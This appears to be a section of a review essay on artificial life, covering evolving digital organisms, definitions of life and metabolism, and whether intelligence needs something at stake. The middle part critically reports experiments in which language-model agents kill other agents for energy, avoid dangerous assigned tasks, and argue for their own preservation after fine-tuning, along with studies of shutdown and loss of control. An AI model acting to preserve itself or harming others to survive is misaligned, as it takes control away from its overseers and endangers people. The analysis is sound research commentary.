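A token's price can rise for reasons unrelated to the agent behind it. Speculators poured money into Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as they appeared. Snipers, automated traders that buy the first supply of a new token before anyone else can, wiped out one generation. Hu and Rong compare the defences against snipers to an evolutionary arms race, but the project's developers wrote those defences. If agents survive because people patch their software or speculate on their tokens, selection can do little to improve the agents themselves.

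Adam and Eve came to differ in one way, despite having identical code. Adam rejected the idea of letting people contribute to its children's design, while Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute this to the agents' different experiences on social media. But language models can also give different answers to the same question by chance, so one pair of agents is not enough to tell whether experience caused the difference. Even if it did, it acted through the agents' memories and did not require them to earn money.

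### Do closed worlds run down?

Hu and Rong use Spore.fun to explore the argument that artificial evolution stalls in closed worlds. Under the second law of thermodynamics, entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, does not decrease in an isolated physical system. Earth's biosphere avoids decay because it takes in sunlight and radiates heat to space. According to the argument, Tierra and Avida ran out of novelty because they were closed, and lasting evolution may need an open world that exchanges energy or information with its surroundings.

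The entropy part of this argument does not carry over to programs. The computer that ran Tierra drew electricity and gave off heat, so it was not an isolated system. The second law therefore did not require the patterns in its memory to become disordered. Such patterns can even become more ordered when nothing enters the memory from outside. In BFF soups with no random mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings, replicators still took over about half the time.

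Some Avida experiments also had an inflow of simulated energy. In those by Chow and colleagues, the number of species levelled off even though resources kept flowing in, so an open supply of energy was not enough to keep the number of species growing.

An inflow of information is also different from an inflow of energy. If a designer feeds a random number into a simulated world at every step, the world gains information but its organisms gain no energy. Giving every organism exactly one unit of energy per step supplies energy but no new information. Spore.fun's agents received both money and messages from strangers, so even if they had kept producing new kinds of agent, the project could not have shown which inflow was responsible.

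There is a more rigorous argument that closed worlds must eventually stop producing anything new. Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, start from the fact that a finite system with fixed rules and no randomness has only so many possible states. Once it returns to an earlier state, it repeats everything that followed. A row of ten cells, each either 0 or 1, has

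2¹⁰ = 1,024

possible states, so it must start repeating within 1,024 steps. To escape this limit, a system needs some influence from outside. In the models that Adams and colleagues tested, that influence changed the rules by which the cells were updated, and no energy was involved.

This limit cannot explain why Tierra stalled. Tierra's memory held about 60,000 instructions. Even if each instruction had only two possible values, the memory would have 2⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, too many for any computer to run through. Adams and colleagues also point out that the energy reaching Earth's biosphere is simple and fairly uniform, so the biosphere's complexity probably arises inside it.

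Hu and Rong have a better explanation, which doesn't depend on entropy. They argue that Tierra and Avida had fixed instructions and simple environments, and their organisms ran out of new strategies to find. An open world could help by offering new opportunities, but so could a richer closed one.

### Scarcity and shared writing

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a closed world where twenty language-model agents start on a 50-by-50 grid, each with 50 units of energy and a lifespan of at most 100 steps. They eat food, use energy at every step, and can give energy to one another, steal it or use it to have a child. They can also make something new by writing notes, which stay in the world after the writer dies and which other agents can read and edit. Some notes were plain lists of food locations, while others were plans, rules or political manifestos.

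The researchers ran eight versions of this world five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. Other language models then judged how new each note was and which earlier notes it built on. The results for four of the versions were:

| Version | Food | Past steps each agent could see | Average length of run (steps) | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Scarce | 1 | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Long memory | Scarce | 20 | 755 | 2.8 |
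| Abundance | Plentiful | 20 | 419 | 3.7 |
| Unreadable notes | Scarce | 1 | 2,251 | 3.3 |

A larger share of notes were highly novel when food was plentiful, about 1.1 per cent in the abundant version compared with 0.2 per cent in the standard one. But the notes built on one another less. The longest chain of notes, each based on an earlier one, averaged 102 in the abundant version and 175 in the standard one. *TerraLingua* concludes that cumulative culture needs survival pressure, along with readable notes, a manageable memory and a balanced set of motives.

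However, the abundant version differed from the standard one in both food and memory. The long-memory version is a fairer comparison, because it had the same memory as the abundant version but scarce food. Agents in the abundant version wrote more notes each than agents in the long-memory version, although their populations died out sooner. The longer memory therefore seems to explain most of the fall in the number of notes compared with the standard version.

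The difference in chain length may also reflect how long the runs lasted, since runs with plentiful food were only a quarter as long as the standard ones and left less time to build chains. Dividing the average longest chain by the average run length gives about 24 links per 100 steps with plentiful food and about 10 in the standard version. This calculation is rough, because chains do not necessarily grow at a steady rate, but it does not support the idea that scarcity made agents build on earlier work faster.

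The evidence that readable notes matter is stronger, because that comparison changed only whether agents could read the notes and kept the food supply the same. When agents could write notes but not read them, the populations lasted longest of the four, but the chains stayed short and only 0.12 per cent of the notes were highly novel.

### Sharing and killing when food runs out

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) looked more directly at what language-model agents do to stay alive. They adapted Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which agents gather a resource on a grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1, and reproducing uses 150. A piece of food provides 50. Agents can send messages, share energy, or kill another agent and take what it has. The researchers gave the agents no goal but told them that an agent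 dies if its energy falls below zero.

The agents foraged well without being asked to. They explored more widely than a random walk. They gathered two to three times as much energy when the software listed the positions of food as coordinates than when it drew a map. When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced, and their population grew exponentially. In a more crowded world, GPT-4o agents often shared energy and occasionally attacked, while GPT-4.1-mini agents tried to reproduce and rarely shared.

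To create extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. An agent that stays still can last about 20 steps. An agent that immediately kills the other and takes its energy can last about 40 steps before it dies too. In a second version, they added one sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game.

They also tested what happens when a task is dangerous. They told an agent to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. The path was safe in one version and crossed poison in the other, where they warned the agent in its instructions that stepping on the poison would soon be fatal. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model's agents attacked, shared or kept to the task.

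| Model | Attacked | Attacked, with "game" sentence | Shared | Kept to safe task | Kept to dangerous task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
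| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 83 |

All of these percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per model in each version, too few for the small differences to mean much. But GPT-4o's drop from five attacks in six trials to one is large, and the energy rules were the same in both versions. Newer models may behave differently.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have genuine survival instincts, but a single instinct would not easily explain the results of both their experiments. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half of its trials in one experiment but walked towards the poison in every trial of the other. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and usually gave energy away, but avoided the poison in two-thirds of its trials.

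Refusing to cross the poison may not show that an agent put survival before its task. The models that always kept to the dangerous task got only about half as far north as they did on the safe route, probably because the poison killed them first. An agent pursuing only the treasure would also have little reason to set off if it predicted that it would die on the way. A better test would let the agent deliver the treasure before the poison killed it. Refusing under those conditions would be stronger evidence that the agent was protecting itself.

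### The budget or the text?

Masumori and Ikegami think the behaviour comes from human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to survive. A language model trained to continue such writing may produce a plausible next step when given text about a starving agent. The instructions in their experiment also mentioned dying and killing. They got similar results after replacing "attack and kill" with milder phrases, but they do not report a version without any mention of death.

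Training text and prompts can produce self-preserving behaviour in models that have no budget to maintain. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models given extra training on answers that explain why their continued operation matters. In 36 new scenarios, the models whose training answers gave the most explicit reasons argued most strongly for their own preservation. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports that longer prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, and attributes this to the human writing the models learned from.

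*Survive at All Costs* (2026) links risky behaviour under threat to a pattern inside the model associated with self-preservation. The model could have learned this pattern from text, so finding it does not show where the behaviour came from. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies in which models faced shutdown or retraining, and concludes that the studies cannot yet distinguish self-preservation as a means to a goal from simpler reactions to an obviously threatening scenario.

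Budgets can still matter, as two experiments with better comparisons show. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made agents use energy for every token, or small piece of text, that they generated. The energy used was

0.015 × number of tokens × √(model size)

with size measured in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model. Generating 2,000 tokens therefore used 60 units for a model of size 4 and 90 for one of size 9. Agents earned 200 to 800 units by answering a question correctly. The instructions told all of them to survive, and also to maximise either their own energy or the group's.

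With the selfish goal, the three smallest models always lasted all 30 rounds, the largest lasted about five on average, and no agent donated energy. With the group goal, donations made up 29 per cent of one agent's actions, and most donations went to reviving the two largest models. But when the energy used per token no longer depended on model size, no agent ran out of energy or donated any under either goal. So donations on this scale depended on both the goal and the energy budget.

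Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, came closer to separating the two. Six agents began with 38 units of energy each and used 3 a day plus a little for each call to the model, so an agent without income would run out in less than 13 days. They could earn more by solving cybersecurity puzzles, and they elected one agent to assign the puzzles. The researchers compared this world with two altered versions, each run four times:

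- **No instruction to survive.** Agents still died if they ran out of energy. They helped one another about as often as before.
- **Symbolic energy.** Agents could still see and transfer their balances, but running out had no effect. Transfers fell from 41 to 1, and transfers that kept a struggling agent going fell from 12 to 0. The agents continued to compete for control of the puzzles, with 89 contested elections.

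The real consequences of running out therefore mattered more than one sentence about survival. This does not show that the agents wanted to live, since rescuing someone who is in no danger is pointless. Their behaviour could also still come from human writing. A model can learn from it that people help those who are running out of money, and apply this whenever it reads about a low balance.

A clearer test would vary separately what happens to agents and what they read about it:

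| | Agents read that running out will stop them | Agents read nothing about it |
|---|---|---|
| Running out stops them | Ordinary budget | Hidden budget |
| Running out has no effect | False threat | No budget |

If agents attacked and shared just as much under a false threat as under an ordinary budget, the text of the threat would be enough to explain their behaviour. If they came to behave differently under a hidden budget than with no budget, the budget itself would be affecting them, perhaps because they noticed others stopping. The first comparison would be fair only if it used behaviour from before any agent reached zero, because after that agents could discover that the threat was false.

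Even this test would use models that had already learned from human writing. Removing that influence would require a model trained on other material, or one that started untrained and changed only through the survival of its copies. The untrained model would lack the abilities that these projects start with. Whether abilities learned from human text are independent of survival is a separate question.

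## Must something metabolise to be alive?

OpenLife told its agents that they were artificial life, and counted an agent as dead when its balance ran out. Whether any program could be alive depends partly on whether life requires metabolism and what metabolism is. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three meanings of the word and argued that software can satisfy only the weakest.

### Boden's three senses

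Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, examines "strong" artificial life, the idea that creatures in a virtual world could literally be alive.

In the weakest sense, a thing metabolises if it needs energy to exist and to keep existing. Tierra's programs qualify, since they vanish when someone switches off the computer. But this definition rules out very little. It even includes active volcanoes, which Boden says would not exist without huge amounts of energy, though she denies that they metabolise.

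A stronger sense of metabolism adds "individual energy packets, used to power the behaviour of the system". Each creature receives or collects a limited amount of energy, spends it on its activities, and dies when it can't get more. PolyWorld's energy budget follows this pattern, but Boden counts only real energy, so by her standard PolyWorld only simulates metabolism.

Grey Walter's "tortoises", simple robots from around 1950, carried real energy stores in their batteries. They moved around the floor and broke off what they were doing to recharge. OpenLife's agents are an intermediate case. They store money rather than energy, but the money pays for real computing, so an agent stops when it runs out.

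In the strongest sense, metabolism is "the use, and budgeting, of energy for bodily maintenance as well as behaviour". Biologists usually mean this, because they want to explain how bodies form and last. Boden argues that this kind of metabolism requires a lot of chemistry. An organism has to build its molecules from material it takes in, and it needs energy to keep rebuilding its body, which constantly tends to break down. Storing energy helps organisms survive shortages, but it takes further steps. Cells convert food into a few common energy carriers, turn any excess into substances they can store, break those down later and get rid of the waste. Building up and breaking down must also stay in balance.

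Boden argued that simulating metabolism in more detail would not make a program alive. Norns, the inhabitants of the computer game *Creatures*, have 255 simulated chemicals and reactions that represent processes such as using glucose and producing antibodies. Steve Grand, the game's main designer, regarded norns as primitive forms of life. Boden disagreed, because a norn has no actual glucose or metabolism.

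| | Needs energy to exist | Has its own store of real energy | Builds and maintains its own body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual creature with an energy budget | Yes | No, only a simulated one | No |
| Robot that recharges its battery | Yes | Yes | No |
| Living cell | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 1998 report excludes robots "as currently envisaged" from the strongest sense of metabolism. The abstract of the published version, Boden's *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1999), goes further and excludes every robot that has no biochemistry. The report allows for artificial life with its own chemistry, which might not use carbon.

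Boden argues that we should not respond to all this by dropping metabolism as a requirement for life. She sees some scientific reason to add evolution to the traditional list of life's properties, but none to remove metabolism, which biologists keep finding to be crucial.

This answer is not decisive. All known organisms probably belong to one family tree, so biologists have only one example of life to study. Even if everything on that tree metabolises, other life might not. Her conclusion also depends on defining metabolism as chemical. *Alien life* (2003), which repeats the three senses, explains metabolism as "biochemical fine-tuning". Software cannot metabolise in that sense, but whether life requires that kind of metabolism remains an open question.

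### Real evolution inside a computer

Ray, who created Tierra, thought that programs could be alive. *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology* (Ray, 1995) distinguishes simulating life from creating an instance of it. In a simulation of mosquitoes, each record in memory represents a mosquito, whereas a program in Tierra is a pattern that copies itself and doesn't represent anything else. Ray counts a system as living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, whatever it is made of.

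He therefore excludes computer viruses, which copy themselves but do not evolve. He also excludes most simulations of evolution, because their software does the copying and fixed rules determine what survives. Tierra is a doubtful case because its runs eventually stopped producing useful novelty, though Ray could reply that a larger world or a longer run would produce more.

Ray also saw a problem with his own definition. A machine that could debate the nature of life as an equal might neither replicate nor evolve, yet he felt unable to deny that the process inside it was alive. He preferred to ask whether a system contains a genuine instance of some property unique to life, such as evolution. He treated whether to call the system alive as a question of semantics.

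Critics such as Howard Pattee and Stevan Harnad object that a simulation of life is not alive, just as a flight simulator does not fly. Bedau replies in *Artificial Life* that a running program is a physical process that uses physical resources, and that Tierra is not a model of some other ecosystem. Its programs evolve by natural selection and exploit one another, whether or not anyone interprets them that way.

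This reply works for evolution but not for metabolism. A pattern can be copied in any medium that can store it, so when a Tierran program copies itself, the computer holds two copies. Feeding requires a physical transfer of energy or matter. When a PolyWorld creature eats, a stored number rises, but the computer gains no usable energy. Boden and Ray could therefore agree about everything that happens in Tierra and still disagree about whether its programs are alive.

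### Five families of definition

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) sorts definitions of life into five families. The table applies them to a digital organism with its own simulated energy store, such as a PolyWorld creature.

| Family | What life requires | Is the organism alive? | Does its energy budget matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic | Staying ordered by using energy from outside | Only if the computer's electricity counts as the organism's | No, because the units are not physical energy |
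| Chemical | A linked metabolism, genetic system and membrane | No | Only as a model of one part |
| Self-producing | Making one's own parts and boundary | No, because the software provides both | No |
| Darwinian | Reproduction with inherited differences that affect success | Yes, unless the definition requires chemistry | No |
| Cluster | Enough properties from a list | Depends on the list | Possibly, as one item |

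So adding a simulated energy budget hardly ever changes the answer, however much it changes the way the organisms evolve.

The physicist Erwin Schrödinger proposed that organisms are distinctive because they put off decay by eating, drinking and breathing. Bedau notes that candle flames and whirlpools also use energy to keep going, so a thermodynamic definition of life needs a further condition.

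*Life as Plasmas* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) adds several criteria for life. The most important is closure, meaning that a system's own processes maintain the conditions it needs to persist. The paper compares the self-replicating programs of the BFF soup with dusty plasma, a cloud of charged grains in ionised gas. The programs pass on information, but according to the paper, nothing running on ordinary computer hardware can have physical closure. In the plasma, by contrast, grains can form spirals that channel the flow around them, and this flow holds the spirals together. The plasma has no genes, and the paper does not claim that it is alive.

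They consider it decisive that a simulation can be paused indefinitely, whereas the spirals dissolve as soon as the flow stops. But this test could also exclude some organisms. Boden allows that metabolism might stop completely in a frozen spore that later revives. If a spore can pause without dying, being able to pause doesn't show that a program isn't alive.

The evidence on closure is also weak. Hinrichs and colleagues tried three measures on mathematical models of two patterns, one driven from outside and one that maintains itself. Two gave the opposite of the predicted result and the third barely separated the patterns, so they do not claim to have measured a difference in closure. Laboratory plasmas also need an outside voltage and gas flow, much as a program needs a computer.

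The Hungarian biologist Tibor Gánti described a minimal chemical cell called the chemoton. *Autocatalytic Networks at the Basis of Life's Origin and Organization* lists its three linked parts: a metabolism that makes more of its own ingredients, a genetic system and a membrane. *Protocell Dynamics* says that these parts depend on one another in modern cells, but that it is too improbable that they did so from the beginning. A definition of life that strictly requires a chemoton might therefore exclude the earliest ancestors of cells.

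A PolyWorld creature has genes and simulated energy, but it does not use the energy to make its genes or a boundary. Bejjani and colleagues' foragers come a little closer to metabolising because they have to collect the biomass that makes up their bodies, though this biomass, like PolyWorld's energy, is only a quantity in memory.

In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined *autopoiesis*, or self-making. An autopoietic system continually produces the parts that keep its processes going, including its boundary with its surroundings. *Is Research on "Synthetic Cells" Moving to the Next Level?* describes how a cell does this by making and destroying its components with energy from its environment. Chemicals that make more of one another in a flask aren't autopoietic, because the flask provides the boundary.

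Boden describes a simulation of autopoiesis that Milan Zeleny published in 1977. On a grid, a catalyst turns pairs of simple units into links, which join to form a closed membrane. Fresh units can pass through the membrane, but the catalyst and loose links cannot get out, so production continues inside. When part of the membrane breaks down, its links can rejoin.

Stepney (2025) notes in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* that Maturana and Varela's original model, which Zeleny developed further, leaves out energy. A simulated cell can therefore produce itself without an energy budget, and having one does not make PolyWorld's creatures self-producing. Neither Zeleny nor Maturana and Varela considered the simulated cell alive, because they required living things to produce themselves in physical space.

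The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen reached a similar conclusion about software with a different argument. He argued that an organism contains whatever brings about each of its parts, whereas a machine's parts have outside causes, and that a running program is a machine. Stepney reports that later researchers have drawn conflicting conclusions from his work. She assumes that virtual life is possible, and to count a system as alive she requires it to make itself, pursue its own goals and keep adapting in new ways. No virtual system yet does all three, but she suggests that some may be partially alive.

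In 1994 a NASA panel defined life as "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". Hintze drops the word "chemical", arguing that artificial life studies life as it could be and not only life on Earth. Without that word, Geb's agents, which have nothing to eat, count as alive as easily as PolyWorld's do.

A standard objection to defining life by reproduction or evolution is that mules are alive but cannot reproduce. Chodasewicz (2013) argues in *Evolution, reproduction and definition of life* that this reasoning is mistaken. *The essence of life* raises the related problem that an individual can sustain itself but only a lineage can evolve. One could answer both objections by defining life for whole populations and counting a mule as alive because it comes from a population that evolves. But Boden finds it odd that whether an animal is alive should depend on something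 outside the animal.

*On the Liveliness of Artificial Life* (Koh and Ling, 2023) defines life by a cluster of seven properties, including a program, a boundary, a source of energy and the ability to regenerate, together with a rule that admits viruses. It accepts electricity and processor cycles as a computer virus's metabolism, and concludes that some computer viruses are as alive as bacteria. The argument relies on the weakest of Boden's three senses of metabolism, since the virus neither stores the electricity nor uses it to maintain a body.

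*Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* points out that every such list of life's properties comes from the one example of life we have. Bedau adds that a list cannot explain why its properties occur together. Evolution explains many of these properties, and metabolism has a role in it because a physical system has to last long enough to evolve.

### Does any organism sustain itself?

Hintze tested whether language models can meet the Darwinian definition of life. In his main design, a small model outputs a string that serves as its genome. Software that he calls "the box" runs this string as a program, and the program trains a new model to output the same string. The box samples each model's output with some randomness, so copies sometimes contain errors, which act as mutations.

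In the first three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. All the mutations were fatal, because almost any change broke the code. Hintze then added comments, which the computer ignores, to the genome. A harmless mutation appeared in one comment, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it. In later experiments, selection improved how well the models replicated.

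In another design, models copied and mutated their own weights, the numbers that determine what they output. Twelve populations evolved to disable the line of code that caused mutations by turning it into a comment, and from then on they copied themselves perfectly. Under the Darwinian definition they stopped being alive, although they were still reproducing. Boden had objected to making evolution part of the definition by imagining a species that copies itself without error, and these populations are a real example, at least in software.

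One could object that none of these models is self-sustaining, because they rely on a computer and software they did not make. Hintze replies that no known organism supplies everything it needs. Humans have to get certain amino acids from food, and a virus uses its host's entire metabolism. He compares the box to a host cell.

This reply works against the view that living things must be self-sufficient, which Boden does not hold. In her account, organisms take in matter and energy, and they count as metabolising because of what they do with them. A person cannot make every amino acid, but their cells build proteins from the ones in food and replace those proteins as they wear out. Hintze's models do not maintain the computer they run on, and a trained model is a file that stays intact without doing any work.

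The models therefore metabolise only in the weakest sense, which is that they need energy. They have no energy store of their own, though running them on a robot that had to recharge its battery could give them one. Even then, the robot would not build or repair its own body.

The comparison with viruses is the best part of the reply. A virus particle has no metabolism of its own, so anyone who considers it alive cannot require every living thing to have one. But biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, so Boden could exclude them. The comparison also fails because a virus uses the metabolism of a cell that builds and maintains itself, and the box has no such metabolism for a language model to use.

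According to Benner (2010), in *Q&A*, the NASA panel's members explained that "self-sustaining" meant only that life must not need an intelligent being to provide for it, not that it must be self-sufficient. Hintze's examples do not answer this version of the objection, because amino acids and host cells exist without anyone supplying them, whereas people supply the box and its electricity. The condition would be too strict for individuals, since a houseplant is alive even if it would die without its owner. It makes more sense for life as a whole, which existed on Earth long before there was anyone to look after it.

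### What depends on the word

Hintze argues that being alive matters for moral status and regulation. He warns that someone could breed a small replicator to exploit a security weakness, but that risk depends only on the replicator's ability to evolve. A law could cover software that copies itself with inherited changes without deciding whether it is alive. Calling a program alive would not settle its moral status either, since bacteria are alive and few people think it is wrong to kill them. Whether anything can matter to a system that doesn't have to keep itself going is a separate question.

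The results of the experiments on evolution don't depend on how life is defined. For example, Lenski and colleagues found that the evolution of the EQU function depended on rewards for simpler functions, which holds whether or not Avida's organisms were alive.

Whether we call these programs alive also has little effect on what biologists can learn from these worlds. Ray hoped the worlds would provide a second example to compare with life on Earth. They can do so for questions about evolution, because the programs really do evolve. PolyWorld can show how selection acts on creatures with limited energy, but not how matter first came to feed and maintain itself, because Yaeger wrote eating and energy stores into the rules.

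## Does intelligence need something at stake?

Living bodies fall apart unless they keep rebuilding themselves. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that this is why things matter to organisms. Ezequiel Di Paolo and Evan Thompson later made the idea part of the *enactive* view of the mind, which holds that thinking develops from an organism's efforts to stay alive. If that is right, a program with nothing at stake could solve hard problems without being intelligent in the full sense.

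### The argument from precariousness

*Precariousness* is the condition of a system that falls apart unless its own activity keeps it going. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. An organism is precarious, so it must act or perish.
2. Because it can perish, some things are good for it and others are bad.
3. Its surroundings therefore have meaning for it, for instance as food or as danger.
4. Intelligence in the full sense is making sense of such a world.
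5. A system that risks nothing has no such world, so it is not intelligent in the full sense.

In *Living Ways of Sense Making*, Thompson (2011) comes close to the first four steps when he writes that living is "sense-making in precarious conditions". He says this describes how life appears to us and is not a definition.

Thompson's main example is a bacterium looking for food. While the level of a nutrient such as sucrose is rising, the cell keeps swimming in the same direction. When the level falls, the cell tumbles at random until it faces a direction in which the level rises again. Sucrose would have the same molecular structure if there were no bacteria, but Thompson argues that it is *food* only in relation to a cell that lives on it.

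Jonas's account of metabolism explains why the cell needs food. A cell constantly replaces its molecules, so only their pattern lasts. The cell is free to change its material but can't stop changing it, a condition Jonas called "needful freedom". Its needs also point it towards the future, because it has to get its next supply before the present one runs out.

None of this shows that systems with nothing at stake can't have minds. Thompson writes in *Précis of Mind in Life* that "where there is life there is mind". This makes life sufficient for mind, but it doesn't imply that life is necessary, just as fire produces heat but other things do too. He adds that mind in its most developed forms belongs to life, which comes closer to ruling out minds in machines but needs its own argument.

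### Is survival good for whatever survives?

A candle flame also keeps itself going. Its heat melts the wax and draws in fresh air, and if either stops, the flame goes out. If being able to perish were enough to make things good or bad for a system, a draught would be bad for the flame in the way that poison is bad for a dog, which hardly anyone believes.

Di Paolo answers that the system must also be *adaptive*, meaning that it monitors how well it is doing and adjusts when conditions get worse. Thompson accepts this amendment, pointing to chemical bubbles that make and repair their own membranes but have no metabolism inside. These bubbles produce themselves but, unlike bacteria, can't adapt to their surroundings.

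Adaptivity rules out the flame, but it makes the role of danger less clear. Suppose two robots monitor their batteries and return to a charger when the charge is low. One of them has a hidden backup battery that will never run out. The robots run the same program and behave identically, but only the one without the backup can run out of power. According to the argument, the charger matters only to that robot. A defender of the argument can accept this, but then the danger doesn't explain how either robot finds the charger, although it might explain why evolution would produce such a program.

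Organisms also do things that are bad for their own survival. Pacific salmon stop eating when they swim upriver to breed, and they die soon afterwards. If the journey is good for the salmon, it must be good for some reason other than their survival.

### Does a simulated death count?

When a PolyWorld creature runs out of energy, the software removes it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) defends the philosopher John Searle's distinction between simulating a thing and producing it, as do critics who deny that simulated life is alive. By the same reasoning, a PolyWorld creature that runs out of energy does not actually starve.

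That is right about starvation, but deleting the creature does end something real, because its neural network stops running and no longer affects the other creatures. The argument from precariousness depends on whether a system's own activity keeps it going, and this seems to be true in PolyWorld, where creatures that find food last longer than those that don't.

A better objection is that a bacterium decays when it stops working, without anyone arranging it, whereas a PolyWorld creature disappears when it stops eating only because the software has a rule that removes it.

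Some simulated creatures do depend on their own activity in the stronger way. Those in ordinary Lenia, for example, can vanish without any rule for deleting them. By this standard, a Lenia creature is more precarious than a PolyWorld creature, despite having no energy budget. So a program does not necessarily have to take in energy to be precarious.

If a language-model agent stops because its account is empty, somebody can add money and restart it from a backup with the same memories. Running out of money, unlike death, can therefore be reversed.

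A robot body would not satisfy Bishop and Nasuto either. They endorse Alexander Lerchner's argument that a robot's program deals only with symbols, because sensors turn physical forces into numbers before the program handles them and motors turn the results back into movement. But eyes and ears also convert physical forces into electrical signals, so conversion alone can't be the problem. The argument relies on their further claim that what a machine computes depends partly on how an observer interprets it. They still allow that a machine with the right physical organisation could be conscious.

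### Needs that a designer chose

PolyWorld's creatures need food because Yaeger designed them that way. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) distinguishes purposes that come from outside, like a thermostat's, from those that come from an organism's own organisation. An ordinary thermostat is unharmed if the room gets cold, whereas a heart is kept alive by the body it pumps blood around.

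This contrast can't depend on who made the system. Biologists assembled the genome of the smallest synthetic cell, but the cell still needs nutrients to maintain itself. Animals didn't choose to get hungry, either. A need belongs to a system if meeting it keeps the system going, even if a designer decided that the system would have that need.

Even that may not be enough. Suppose a thermostat's casing would crack in a frost, so that by heating the room it also protects itself. Its activity then helps keep it in existence, but it would be odd to say it wants to be warm. One reason may be that a thermostat doesn't build or repair any of its parts. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat internal purpose as one sign among several, not enough on its own to separate every organism from every possible machine.

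A language-model agent with a budget is a mixed case. It does stop when it runs out of money, but its activity does not build the model or the computer it runs on. Its developers could also stop charging it without changing anything else about it.

### Can things matter without survival?

Even bacteria are sometimes attracted to things that don't help them survive. Julius Adler's *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969) showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use, and that mutants unable to use a sugar may still swim towards it. The cell responds to whether a molecule fits its receptors. Someone who thinks intelligence needs something at stake can reply that survival explains why this is a mistake, since the cell is treating a chemical it can't use as food. This is a strength of the argument, because without some standard of success the cell couldn't be wrong.

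But a learned goal can also provide a standard. A chess program that gives away its queen for nothing has made a mistake by the standard of winning. One could object that winning is the programmer's goal, so losing isn't bad *for the program*. But people also learn goals from others. A mathematician may care for years about a conjecture she heard from a teacher, even though it has no effect on her survival.

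Suppose this mathematician becomes unable to die or come to harm, and no longer needs food. She would probably still want to prove the conjecture and still miss her friends. If so, things can matter to someone with nothing at stake in Jonas's sense. Thought experiments like this are weak evidence, and a defender of Jonas could reply that she acquired these concerns while she was mortal. But the defender would then be conceding that concerns can outlast the danger that produced them.

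Di Paolo has looked for sources of value other than metabolism. In *Homeostatic Adaptation to Inversion of the Visual Field and Other Sensorimotor Disruptions* (2000), he evolved simulated robots to approach lights while keeping the activity of their artificial neurons within set limits. When a neuron's activity went outside its limits, its connections began to change. Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right sensors, which at first made them move away from the light. Some eventually learned to approach it again, although they had never encountered the swap during evolution.

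*Organismically-Inspired Robotics* (2003) suggests that a robot could have a way of life to maintain, made up of habits that last only if it keeps practising them. If such habits can make things matter to the robot, metabolism is only one way to have something at stake.

### Four things people call intelligence

The fourth step of the argument defines intelligence "in the full sense" as making sense of a world that matters. Many researchers define it differently. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, define intelligence as flexible problem-solving, following a line they attribute to the psychologist William James: "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it". In one of their examples, experimenters moved a tadpole's eyes to its tail, and the tadpole could still learn from what it saw even though the eyes didn't connect directly to its brain.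 They think engineers should learn from living things, but their definition does not require the problem-solver to be alive.

It helps to keep four senses apart:

| Sense | What it requires | Would proving a hard theorem show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Solving a wide range of problems, including new ones | Yes, within mathematics |
| Meaning | Things being good or bad for the system | No |
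| Agency | Acting on goals of the system's own | Not by itself |
| Consciousness | Having experiences | No |

Enactive accounts of agency set a high standard. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, conclude that a large language model is not an autonomous agent, partly because it neither produces itself nor generates its own goals. For López-Díaz and Gershenson, an agent must not only keep itself going but also anticipate what may happen and change how it deals with its surroundings accordingly, so a bacterium that only drifted and repaired itself would not qualify.

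The argument also appears in debates about consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes an "organismic" theory, which ties experience to the regulation of a living body. Under this theory, a conscious AI would have to maintain itself, have real metabolic needs, and have feelings that reflect how well it is surviving. The paper warns that building such a machine might create something that can suffer. Theories that tie consciousness to computation are less demanding, and under them even some of these features might be relevant.

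Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, imagine having to unplug either an AI that begs us not to or a premature baby's incubator. They would unplug the AI, because they believe that only a living body that maintains itself can have experiences. They consider the objection that a machine might have experiences without such a body, and reply that these would be so unlike ours that we should not call them consciousness. This reply is about how to use the word, so it leaves open whether the machine would feel anything.

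Their AI mimics human emotion perfectly, so their argument does not show any limit on what a machine can do, even if they are right about consciousness.

### A counterexample from mathematics

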